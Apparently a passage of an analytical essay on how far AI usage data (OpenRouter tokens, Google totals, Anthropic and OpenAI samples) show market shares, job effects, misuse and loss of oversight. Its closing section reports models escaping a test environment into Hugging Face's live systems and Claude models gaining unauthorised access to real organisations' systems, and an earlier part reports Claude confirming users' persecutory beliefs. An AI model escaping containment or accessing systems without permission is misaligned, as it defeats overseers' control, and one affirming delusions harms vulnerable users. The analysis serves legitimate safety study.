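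If the world total doubled between spring and autumn, as Google's API traffic did, it reached 10 to 14 quadrillion tokens a month. OpenRouter's September traffic, about 537 trillion tokens over a full 30 days, would then be 4% to 5% of the total. Its share would have stayed at 2% only if traffic in the rest of the world had grown about 4.5-fold in four months, and there is no sign of that in Google's figures. In late November, when OpenRouter processed 250 trillion tokens in a week, its share may have been between 7% and 10%, but its traffic fell again in December.

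Zhang and colleagues found that OpenRouter's token volume grew no faster than Google's total. That may hold over the whole period they studied, which starts in early 2024, but it doesn't hold for the year to May 2026, when Google's total rose 6.7-fold and OpenRouter's rose about 12-fold.

### Company totals that count different things

At the rates Google reported in April and July, its API customers used between 0.7 and 0.95 quadrillion tokens a month, less than a third of the 3.2 quadrillion total. Most of the rest presumably came from Google's own products, such as the AI answers in its search engine.

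How well OpenRouter represents AI use depends on whether the question is about API use or all AI use. All of its traffic comes through an API, and it now accounts for a sizeable part of the world's API traffic. Google's total also includes AI summaries shown to people who typed a search and may not have wanted one, so comparing the two mixes those searches with use by programs that developers wrote.

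A third kind of figure, a running total, appeared in December. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reports the total for a single model from its launch on 18 November to 4 December. That averages about 4.3 billion tokens a minute, roughly a seventh of the rate Google gave for its whole API in October. Because a running total can't fall, it wouldn't show whether customers lost interest after the first week. EconoTimes also notes that the total doesn't show revenue.

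Even a consistent series of token counts doesn't measure demand alone. Pichai (2026) told investors in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google remained "supply constrained", so its token counts also reflect how much computing capacity it had. Companies also split text into tokens differently, so adding up their announced counts gives a rough figure at best.

### What a few percent of coverage can establish

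If we assume nothing about the traffic a source doesn't cover, the true worldwide share of open-weight models could be anywhere from *c·s*, if they account for none of the remaining tokens, to *c·s* + (1 − *c*), if they account for all of them. The table applies these bounds to the April figure of 48.4%.

| Coverage | Lowest possible worldwide share | Highest possible worldwide share |
|---|---|---|
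| 2% | 1% | 99% |
| 5% | 2% | 97% |
| 10% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 24% | 74% |
| 80% | 39% | 59% |

The gap between the two limits is always 1 − *c*, so a source would need to cover 80% of all tokens to narrow it to 20 percentage points. OpenRouter's growth during 2026 hardly narrowed the gap.

Information about the missing traffic narrows the range much more. Google's best-known models are closed. If all 3.2 quadrillion of its monthly tokens went to closed models, open-weight models could have handled at most 1.8 of the 5 quadrillion tokens in the lower estimate of the world total (36%), or 3.8 of the 7 quadrillion in the higher one (54%). Subtracting the closed-model tokens on OpenRouter lowers each maximum by at most one percentage point. The minimum is still about 1%.

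These ceilings rest on assumptions that could be wrong. They are too low if Google's total includes tokens from other companies' open-weight models or from its own, Gemma, which Pichai reports people had downloaded more than 900 million times by July. They are also too low if the world total omits tokens from models that firms run on their own machines, because nearly all of that use is open-weight. Adding a quadrillion such tokens to the higher estimate would raise its ceiling from 54% to 60%. The calculation also combines an April share with May volumes and treats every company's tokens as equal.

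Giving a single estimate of the worldwide open-weight share, rather than a range, requires guessing the share outside OpenRouter. If OpenRouter covers 2% of all use, a guess of 10% gives a worldwide share of 10.8% and a guess of 40% gives 40.2%, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the guess.

### Who ends up in OpenRouter's data

Zhang and colleagues call OpenRouter's buyers the segment most sensitive to price and capability. These buyers are quicker to try a cheap new model, so OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the worldwide share of open-weight models and of newly released ones.

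Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within about twelve weeks. How fast old models lose customers across all AI use is harder to predict, because OpenRouter lacks both large businesses and the developers' own consumer apps. Zhang and colleagues expect large businesses to move more slowly, because a business that has tested and approved one version has reason to keep it. They expect the consumer apps to move at least as fast as OpenRouter, since a developer usually switches everyone to the new model on release day.

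The businesses missing from these samples are large. According to Pichai, nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to July 2026, which adds up to at least close to 500 trillion. OpenRouter's entire traffic in the year to June was 678 trillion. Most of these customers probably ran Gemini models, so leaving them out makes closed models look less important than they are. It probably also understates office work, customer service and other routine business uses compared with programming. But the cautious companies that avoid marketplaces may also run open-weight models in their own data centres, and leaving out that use would make closed models look more important.

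OpenRouter's task labels come only from customers who let the company analyse their prompts in return for a discount. Law firms and hospitals have more reason to refuse than hobbyists do, so the labels probably underrepresent confidential work. The token totals for each model don't have this problem because they include all customers.

Aubakirova and colleagues assigned each account to a region by its billing location and found that more than half of OpenRouter's use came from outside the United States. This method probably overstates use in countries with many software firms and understates it where people mainly use software made abroad. For example, if an American company runs a homework app for students in Kenya, all of the app's traffic counts as American. Similarly, if a multinational pays for 20 offices through one account, all of their use is assigned to one country.

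A single large application can shift the totals. Suppose open-weight models have 30% of a marketplace's tokens, and a coding app with another 20% switches its default from a closed model to an open-weight one. The open-weight share jumps to 50% because of one company's decision. In data on 277 applications collected by Zhang and colleagues, a leading model's share inside an application halves in about 12 weeks when every application counts equally. It halves in about 6 weeks when applications are weighted by tokens, mainly because the largest coding agents replace models so quickly. The 6-week figure describes where the tokens go, but a typical application is closer to the 12-week figure.

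### What the chat samples leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic draw samples from their own products, so those samples can represent each company's users well, but the share of all chatbot use they cover has been changing quickly. Rijo cites estimates by the measurement firm Comscore for seven AI assistants in the United States. ChatGPT's share of prompts fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Claude and the other four assistants together accounted for the remaining 20% in June. Comscore didn't publish the size of its panels or a margin of error, so the exact levels are uncertain.

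If those estimates are roughly right, OpenAI's data covered about half of American prompts by mid-2026, before excluding business accounts. The people who moved to other assistants may also have used AI for different things than those who stayed. If students were especially likely to leave ChatGPT, for example, tutoring's share of OpenAI's data would fall even if students wanted as much tutoring as before.

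The biggest gap in the published samples is Gemini. Its app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, but Google has published no breakdown of their requests comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Many people have Gemini on their phones because Google put it there, so they may use it for shorter and more casual requests than Claude's users make, though nobody outside Google can check this.

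The dates of a sample can also distort it. Anthropic found that tax conversations were about eight times as common on 14 and 15 April, around the American tax deadline, as on an average day in May. If one of the seven-day samples in earlier Economic Index reports had included two such days, tax conversations would have looked at least three times as common as usual. Anthropic's switch to daily sampling removes this problem but makes the new figures harder to compare with the old ones.

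### What publishers gain from the figures

Nearly all of this information comes from companies that benefit when AI looks popular. A company that gives investors a false number takes a serious legal risk, so selective reporting is a more realistic concern than invented figures. Google's disclosures give some idea of how much choice companies have in what they report. In May it gave a monthly total for all its products, in July a rate per minute for its API, and in December a running total for one model. Pichai told investors in July that daily users of the Gemini app had tripled in a year but didn't say how many there were. Rijo notes that the October results also omitted daily use, the app's revenue, and the number of people who pay for Google's AI plans.

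A company that can choose which measure to publish each quarter will rarely have to publish one that has fallen, so readers who collect the announcements will see growth almost everywhere. There may still be innocent reasons for each choice.

Aubakirova and colleagues wrote OpenRouter's first study. Three of the five worked at OpenRouter and the other two at its investor, a16z. These ties are a reason to discount their claim that the data are representative, but a much weaker reason to doubt the token counts, because customers' bills also depend on them.

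The later academic papers are more independent, but OpenRouter still decided who received the detailed records. The licence doesn't let the researchers pass on the original data, so other economists can't rerun the analysis without their own agreement. Academics also benefit from presenting a dataset as important. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* describes its evidence as "economy-wide", which overstates the reach of data from one marketplace. Borri and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge that OpenRouter's data probably overrepresent developers and sophisticated users.

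### When trends are more reliable than levels

Researchers who study changes in AI use can still measure them correctly with a biased source, as long as the bias stays constant. For example, if OpenRouter always overstates the open-weight share by 20 percentage points, a rise from 40% to 50% on OpenRouter means that the true share rose from 20% to 30%, which is the same ten-point increase.

A biased sample can reliably show trends in wider AI use only if the bias stays the same, which is most plausible when the same people stay in the sample. OpenRouter's customers have changed too fast to assume this. Its monthly traffic grew more than fivefold between April and September 2026, so most of the tokens in September came from use that didn't exist in April. Open-weight models may have gained share because existing customers switched to them, or because new customers already preferred them. The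 licensed records could show which explanation is right, since they link each anonymous account's activity over time.

OpenRouter's growth is a poor guide to the growth of AI. Zhang and colleagues found that customers' spending there grew at a rate equivalent to 10- to 30-fold a year, while OpenAI's total revenue grew about 3-fold and Anthropic's about 4.5-fold. Much of the marketplace's growth must therefore reflect its success in attracting business.

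Zhang and colleagues also show how to test whether a trend comes from a changing mix of customers. Suppose two applications each process 50 trillion tokens, and an old model handles 80% of the tokens in the first and 20% in the second. Its overall share is 50%. If the second application triples in size, the model's overall share falls to 35%, even though its share within each application stays the same. To see whether this explained the decline of leading models, they split each model's lost share into the part due to changes within applications and the part due to changes in the applications' sizes.

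For 77 leading models, changes inside applications accounted for 116% of the decline in share in the first half-year, and changes in the applications' sizes for −16%. The second figure is negative because applications that relied on older models grew slightly faster than the rest, which partly offset the losses. So on OpenRouter, models lose share because applications drop them. Each application's page shows only its ten most used models, so the test can't track a model once it falls out of that list. It also can't show whether companies outside OpenRouter behave the same way. But the result is much stronger evidence of a real change in behaviour than the marketplace totals alone.

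Researchers can also compare sources whose biases differ. For example, agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 12% to 77% between November 2025 and September 2026, and weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold between January and June. If developers had only moved between OpenAI's products and OpenRouter, one of the two would have lost traffic. Both grew, so agent use almost certainly grew among developers in general. This is weaker evidence about everyone else, because both sources lean heavily towards people who write software.

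OpenAI's data on individual ChatGPT users probably understate programming's share of AI use, since they exclude Codex, while OpenRouter's data probably overstate it, since its customers are mostly developers. Even with both measured in the same unit, the worldwide share might not lie between the two figures, because neither source includes most of the traffic from Codex and Claude Code, which is largely programming. If that traffic is large enough, the true share could be higher than either source shows.

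## What usage data can show about jobs

Predicting from heavy use of AI for a task that the workers who do it will lose their jobs, as people often do, requires assuming that the AI succeeds at the task, that it replaces work instead of adding to it, and that employers respond by hiring less.

Suppose ten people at a company answer 1,000 customer questions a week, and the company starts sending 400 of them to a model. If the model resolves 300, people still have 700 to answer, which is work for seven. If instant replies encourage customers to ask 300 more questions that need a person, there is work for ten again. Otherwise, the company could dismiss three people, leave jobs unfilled when staff quit, or give three people other work. The usage record would show 400 customer-service requests in every case.

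Usage data provide little evidence on the first premise, because Anthropic's success rates are Claude's own judgements of transcripts. They provide some indirect evidence on the second. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations with those from the worst-paid third. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn in the better-paid group, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. People were clearly still involved in the work, though a company might need fewer people to do it.

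The third premise requires evidence from employers. When Anthropic interviewed people at companies that use Claude, it heard about few layoffs but reduced hiring. At Anthropic itself, Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring as agents worked more hours. At a growing company, a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior hires.

### Reading exposure from share prices

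*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* looks for a direct link between agents and hiring. OpenRouter's accounts are anonymous, so the four economists who wrote it couldn't see how much AI each company used. Instead, they inferred each company's exposure to agents from its share price.

If a company's shares tend to rise in weeks when agent use grows unusually fast, investors presumably expect the company to benefit from agents. For each company, the economists fitted this equation to 26 weeks of data:

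share return = *a* + *β* × growth in agentic tokens + *m* × market return + unexplained part

The number *β* (beta) is the company's exposure. Including the market return keeps a company from looking exposed just because most shares rose that week.

Health companies had the most negative average exposure of ten industries. In a week when agentic tokens grew one standard deviation faster than usual (about 36 percentage points), their shares did about 0.47% worse than the market's movement would predict.

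"High exposure" therefore means a company's shares do well when agent use grows. A company that investors expect agents to ruin would have a negative beta and count among the least exposed.

To check the measure, the economists searched companies' later financial filings for mentions of AI agents. On average, 5.5% of companies mentioned them within six months. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher were 1.4 percentage points more likely to do so. Exposure is therefore loosely related to what companies do or plan.

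### What happened to job postings

The economists combined these exposures with job postings from the data company Lightcast. They matched 34.8 million US postings, about 18% of those in Lightcast's data, to 1,784 listed companies. They then compared each company's average monthly postings over the following months with its average over the previous three.

One of the two main tests measured companies' exposure again each month. The other fixed it just before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025 and tracked job postings after that. The table shows how much lower posting growth was for a company with exposure one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for industry, size, recent performance and other characteristics. If exposure follows a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above average is more exposed than about 84% of companies.

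| Test | Over six months | Over nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure measured each month | −2.11% | −3.20% |
| Same, also allowing for exposure to AI in general | −2.47% | −2.96% |
| After Claude Code 2.0 | −4.73% | −4.33% |
| Same, also allowing for exposure to AI in general | −4.15% | −3.88% |

All eight estimates are statistically significant. For an average company, the −4.15% estimate means about 82 fewer postings out of roughly 2,000 over six months.

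These are differences between companies, so they don't show that total hiring fell. Over the nine months after the release, the least exposed quarter of companies advertised about 7% more jobs a month than before, while the most exposed quarter advertised about 1% fewer, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the gap between the two groups came from growth at the least exposed companies. Exposure alone explains only about 1% of the variation in six-month posting growth, so it is a poor guide to any single company.

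The next table shows which jobs were affected over the six months after the release, allowing for exposure to AI in general.

| Type of posting | Postings of this type | The company's other postings |
|---|---|---|
| Senior title | −0.4% | −4.5% |
| Asks for six or more years' experience | +1.5% | −4.9% |
| Junior title | −5.0% | −3.7% |
| Expects use of AI tools | −0.2% | −5.2% |

The decline is concentrated in non-senior jobs, most of which aren't entry-level. Junior titles make up about 10% of postings and senior titles about 11%, and the rest are for jobs between the two. The difference between junior titles and the rest is too small to be meaningful.

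Average advertised pay didn't fall at exposed companies, but that average can rise just because a company posts fewer low-paid jobs.

### How well the result holds up

The usage data come from one marketplace with a small share of the world's tokens, but the method only requires OpenRouter's weekly growth to move in step with agent use elsewhere. A bigger problem is that there was little agent traffic when the economists measured exposure for the Claude Code test. OpenRouter handled about 7 trillion agentic tokens from April to September 2025, roughly what it handled in half a day by September 2026. That period also includes the unexplained spike in May.

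Random noise of this kind would normally hide a real relationship rather than create a false one. But 26 weeks is short, and a company's beta can reflect any other news that coincided with fast or slow token growth. The 26 weeks before the release began on 31 March 2025. Two days later, the US government announced sweeping tariffs and share prices swung sharply. Some companies that look exposed to agents may actually have been exposed to tariffs, which could also have affected their hiring.

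The economists' robustness checks address part of this objection. They compared companies within the same industry and repeated the monthly test with windows of 20 to 34 weeks. The 20-week window excludes April 2025 from most of the measurements. The six-month estimate shrinks from −2.11% to −1.53% but remains significant. It also holds when they control for other factors known to drive share prices. They report these checks for the monthly test but not for the Claude Code test, where the tariff weeks matter most.

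Share prices may also reflect hiring plans. If investors already expected a company to save money by hiring less, its shares might have responded more to news about AI. Exposure was fixed before the release, so later price movements could not affect it, but earlier expectations could. The economists found no significant relationship between exposure and job postings in any month from January 2024 until the release, which counts against a long-standing difference between the companies. However, the monthly estimates are imprecise, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for October 2025, so the test could easily miss a small difference.

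The best evidence that agents matter comes from a comparison with other AI use. The economists calculated a second exposure measure from the growth of tokens in responses that didn't end in a tool call. This measure was more weakly related to job postings, and that relationship nearly vanished once they included agentic exposure. If the result came only from investors' general enthusiasm for AI, both kinds of token should have predicted postings about equally well.

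Attributing the change to Claude Code 2.0 is harder. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same day, and a 43-day shutdown of the US federal government began two days later. The gap in postings was largest in January and February 2026, at more than 7%. That timing fits the rapid growth of agent traffic over the winter better than an immediate response to one release. The monthly test isn't independent confirmation, because its six-month estimate uses only about seven starting months, which overlap with the period of the Claude Code test.

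The pattern across jobs and industries also fits poorly with agents replacing workers task by task. After the release, the estimated decline was about the same for production and transport jobs (2.8%) as for sales and office jobs (2.7%), although agents could do very little factory work or driving in 2025. The relationship was strongest in health companies and close to zero in technology and telecoms, where one would expect coding agents to have the most effect. The monthly test fits replacement better, with a larger decline in sales and office jobs (1.6%) than in production and transport jobs (0.7%). Still, something that slowed hiring across whole companies could explain much of the result.

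### Why open-weight agents predict so little

The economists also measured exposure to agents running on open-weight and closed models separately. After the Claude Code release, higher exposure to closed-model agents predicted 4.67% lower job-posting growth over six months. Higher exposure to open-weight agents predicted 0.22% higher growth, a difference indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that the decline is mainly associated with closed frontier models.

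The open-weight result is weak evidence because open-weight models accounted for only 9% of agentic tokens in the weeks used to measure exposure. That is about 0.6 trillion tokens over half a year, so one large customer could change the weekly growth rate.

In the monthly test, which includes later weeks when open-weight models handled far more agent traffic, the estimates were −0.99% for open-weight agents and −1.96% for closed ones. The open-weight estimate has a margin of error from about −2.6% to +0.7%, which includes the closed estimate, so the true values could be the same.

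Share prices may also respond more to news about closed models. In a related study, Borri and colleagues found that shares of companies with high exposure to AI in general outperformed those of companies with low exposure by 1.7% in the five days around major developers' model releases. A launch may both move share prices and raise token use, in which case a company's exposure partly measures its sensitivity to AI news. Open-weight models could then replace just as much work per task as closed models without this test detecting it.

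### Exposure measured from observed tasks

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced *observed exposure*, a measure that estimates how much of an occupation's work Claude already does. A task counts if a language model, alone or with extra software, could in theory at least double the speed of the work, and if Claude's usage records include enough work-related use of it. Fully automated use gets full weight and collaborative use gets half. Anthropic then averages across the occupation's tasks, weighting each by the time workers spend on it.

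Suppose a clerk spends 50% of the week entering data, 30% writing letters, and 20% meeting visitors. Claude's users fully automate data entry, so that time counts in full. They write letters together with Claude, so that time counts by half. Time spent meeting visitors doesn't count. The clerk's observed exposure is therefore 50% + 15% + 0%, or 65%.

Computer programmers had the highest score, at 75%, and data entry workers scored 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had a score of zero. Computer and mathematical jobs as a group scored 33%, although language models could in theory speed up 94% of the work.

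The measure narrows the gap between use and job risk by excluding personal use and giving automation more weight. It doesn't account for the quality of the work or how employers responded. It also has the weaknesses of the automation labels it uses, and it covers only Claude.

Anthropic compared the scores with US survey data on employment. Since late 2022, unemployment had not risen noticeably more among the most exposed quarter of workers than among those with no exposure. The test could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would probably miss a modest slowdown in hiring. People aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. Anthropic found no such drop among older workers. It notes that the young people may have stayed in their existing jobs, found different ones or returned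 to education.

### What Claude users expect

Anthropic's survey of users covers some things that usage records miss. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, but only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time, slightly below the normal annual rate of job loss in the US. Of that 10%, 38% gave AI as a reason, or about 4% of all respondents. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues, with over a third putting the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job above 60%.

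People who delegated more to Claude were more optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding new work. This weakens the case for treating automated use as a direct sign of risk to the user, although enthusiasts may delegate more. People who had already lost their jobs may also have stopped using Claude and dropped out of the sample.

Occupation seems to affect worry about jobs differently than personal habits do. In interviews with 81,000 users in December 2025, Anthropic found that the share of people who saw a threat to their job rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10 points of observed exposure. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link among US workers. Those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Both findings are about beliefs, and employees may not know what their employer plans.

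### Where the two approaches agree and differ

Both approaches point to slower hiring more than mass dismissals, and find that less experienced workers are more affected. But Anthropic found the effect only among people under 26, while the share-price study found it across jobs that ask for up to five years' experience, many of which go to people older than that.

The two measures also identify different workplaces. Two hospitals with the same mix of jobs have the same exposure under a task measure, even if only one has bought agents. Share prices can distinguish between the hospitals' owners, but they can't show which jobs the agents would do. Programmers are at the top of Anthropic's list, yet the share-price study found almost no relationship between its measure and job postings among technology companies.

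The four economists tested Anthropic's measure on their own data by averaging observed exposure across each company's advertised jobs. After the Claude Code release, this average didn't predict posting growth over six or nine months. But in the monthly test, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* reports that higher observed exposure went with 2.6% lower growth over nine months, close to the 3.2% for share-price exposure. That estimate is significant, but Anthropic built the measure partly from usage in November 2025, after some of the postings it was supposed to predict.

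## What usage data can show about misuse and loss of human oversight

Criminals can use AI to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. Usage data mostly help show how often this happens. Assessing the risk also requires knowing how much damage the emails cause, who is exposed, and which safeguards might stop them.

| What an assessment needs | What usage data can provide | What is missing |
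|---|---|---|
| How often the hazard arises | Share of messages, conversations or users that a classifier flags | Cases the classifier misses, and use on other services |
| How severe it is | A rating of how bad the text looks | What happened after the model replied |
| Who is exposed | Country, age group or plan, for some products | People outside the conversation, such as those who receive the phishing email |
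| Which safeguards apply | Some signs of limits on an agent's permissions | How often the safeguards fail |

Anyone who judges risk from usage data alone has to fill the right-hand column with assumptions. They could conclude that AI is fairly safe because harmful use is a tiny share of traffic, or just as easily that people will soon lose control of AI because the use of agents is growing quickly.

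### Whether a tiny share of traffic means a small risk

Arguments that the risk is small usually rest on a large sample of conversations in which a company labeled well under 1% as harmful. The conclusion follows only if the company can detect harmful use, the sample includes the people most likely to cause or suffer harm, and harm grows in proportion to how often harmful use occurs.

Even a sample with no harmful cases rules out less than one might expect. If a fraction *p* of all messages are harmful, the chance that *n* randomly chosen messages include none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

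(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

OpenAI labels about a million messages each month for its Signals dataset. If none were harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harmful messages would be 3 per million. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so up to 7,500 a day could still be harmful.

This assumes a classifier that never misses a case. If it caught only half of them, the limit would be 15,000 a day. Even with a perfect classifier, OpenAI would have to check 7.5 billion messages, or three days of all its traffic, to bring the limit down to one message a day. Random sampling therefore can't offer much reassurance about a use that could do enormous damage even if it happened only once, such as help with a biological weapon.

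OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe it was.

A harder problem is that people can run a harmful operation with messages that look harmless one at a time. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign whose accounts the company had banned. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The centre's local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

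The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a summary on a small news site. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use its models to create campaign content. A topic classifier would reasonably label a request to tidy up a progress report as writing.

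OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the operators connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. A table of ChatGPT use by country would also have listed their messages under the wrong country.

People who misuse AI also move between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users of Chinese-language accounts who got help from ChatGPT with phishing and malware, and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. It also connects an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Each company had seen only part of the actor's activity. If the actor had moved to an open-weight model on its own machines, no company would have seen that use.

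The assumption that harm grows with frequency is probably the weakest, because ranking the Iranian and Russian activities by message count would have put them in the wrong order. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict, and pitched them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, and one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads on a scale of 1 to 6. It rated the Russian campaign Category 5, the first time it had given that rating.

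The same problem arises with money. Suppose one kind of misuse happens 10,000 times a year and costs the victim $100 each time, while another happens once in ten years and costs $1 billion. The rare kind costs an average of $100 million a year, compared with $1 million for the common kind, but in most years the usage data would contain only the common kind.

The reassuring argument holds in a narrower form. If a harm does roughly the same damage each time, and the company has tested its classifier on that harm, then a falling share means less harm per message. A low share also means that a typical conversation is unlikely to involve the harm, which is useful for an individual user to know, but neither fact shows the total amount of harm.

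### When a small percentage is a lot of people

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the percentages of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these percentages into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
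|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.05% is 1.25 million.

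The arithmetic is right, but the estimates are uncertain. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably, and that its system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. If 1.2 million is the number of people the system flagged, the true number is

people flagged × precision / recall

where *precision* is the share of flagged people who really show the signs, and *recall* is another name for sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system catches. With a precision of 50% and a recall of 80%, the true number would be 750,000. With those values swapped, it would be 1.92 million. OpenAI doesn't give either value.

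A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people appeared every week, but would approach 7.8% if different people appeared each week.

None of this shows how much harm ChatGPT does. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in distress, and some of them may get good advice from it. Estimating the harm would require knowing how often ChatGPT responds badly and what happens to the person afterwards. OpenAI reports that its update cut the rate of undesirable responses about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. Its newest model responded as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations on the subject. The remaining 9% can't be applied to the 1.25 million daily messages, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty.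 The standard for a good response is also somewhat uncertain, since the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Conversations that may weaken users' own judgement

Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional use found that people sought support, advice or companionship in 2.9% of Claude.ai conversations, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. These figures measure how common such conversations are, but not whether talking to a chatbot about loneliness, for example, helps someone or makes things worse.

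In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something closer to harm by looking for conversations with what they call *disempowerment potential*. These conversations could give a user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with the model's, or lead the user to act against their own values. For example, someone who asks Claude to script every message to a partner, and sends the messages unchanged, may end up in a relationship that doesn't reflect what they want.

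The researchers took 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious intent. The study therefore covers harm to users but not harm that users do to others. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

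| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| User appears severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | About 0.3% |
| Signs that the user did adopt a distorted view of reality | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user did act against their own values | 0.018% |

The 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations. In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were secretly persecuting them. Signs of actual harm included users writing, after they had sent a message Claude drafted, that it hadn't sounded like them.

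The rates varied widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how much coding is in the sample. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. But if none of Claude's severe cases concerned software, a chatbot of the same size with 5% software conversations and otherwise similar users would have about 120,000.

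Sharma and colleagues consider their estimates of actual harm to be a lower bound, because people who regret following Claude's advice rarely come back to report it. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms would raise the estimates. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, such mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 1,140. In the researchers' tests, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it as long as fewer than 5% were severe.

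The study also found that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. A company that relied on complaints or satisfaction scores to find this kind of harm would probably miss it. Such conversations became more common in the same feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but it is unclear whether Claude changed or a different mix of people began to leave feedback.

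### Whether soaring agent use means that loss of control is near

Agentic tokens on OpenRouter grew about 120-fold between November 2025 and September 2026. The alarming argument treats this growth as evidence that people will soon lose control of AI, in the sense that they could no longer correct or stop it. But what matters for safety is how often agents fail in serious ways that nobody stops:

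serious failures = jobs × share of jobs with dangerous permissions × failure rate × share of failures nobody stops in time

Token counts are a poor measure of the number of jobs and don't measure the other terms at all. The OpenRouter records used in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* don't distinguish an agent that renames holiday photos from one that can move money out of a company's bank account.

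The 120-fold growth in tokens could have come with either more or fewer serious failures. Suppose the average job now uses three times as many tokens as it did in November 2025, which would mean 40 times as many jobs. If permissions and supervision stayed the same, serious failures would rise fourfold if agents became ten times as reliable, but fall by 60% if agents became 100 times as reliable.

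Growth still matters because it creates more opportunities for failure. A failure that happens once in a million jobs would occur about every 100 days on a service that handles 10,000 jobs a day. With 40 times as many jobs, it would occur every two and a half days. People's capacity to supervise also grows much more slowly than the number of agents, as Anthropic's employees have already found. Rapid growth is therefore a good reason to measure permissions and failures directly rather than infer them from growth.

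More frequent failures also wouldn't amount to a loss of control if people kept noticing them and could shut the agent down. Evidence on whether people can do both comes mainly from incidents.

### What incident disclosures add

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the live systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic reviewed its own tests in response, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

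Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's search had missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as severe.

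In all four cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Human error was therefore part of the cause. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models.

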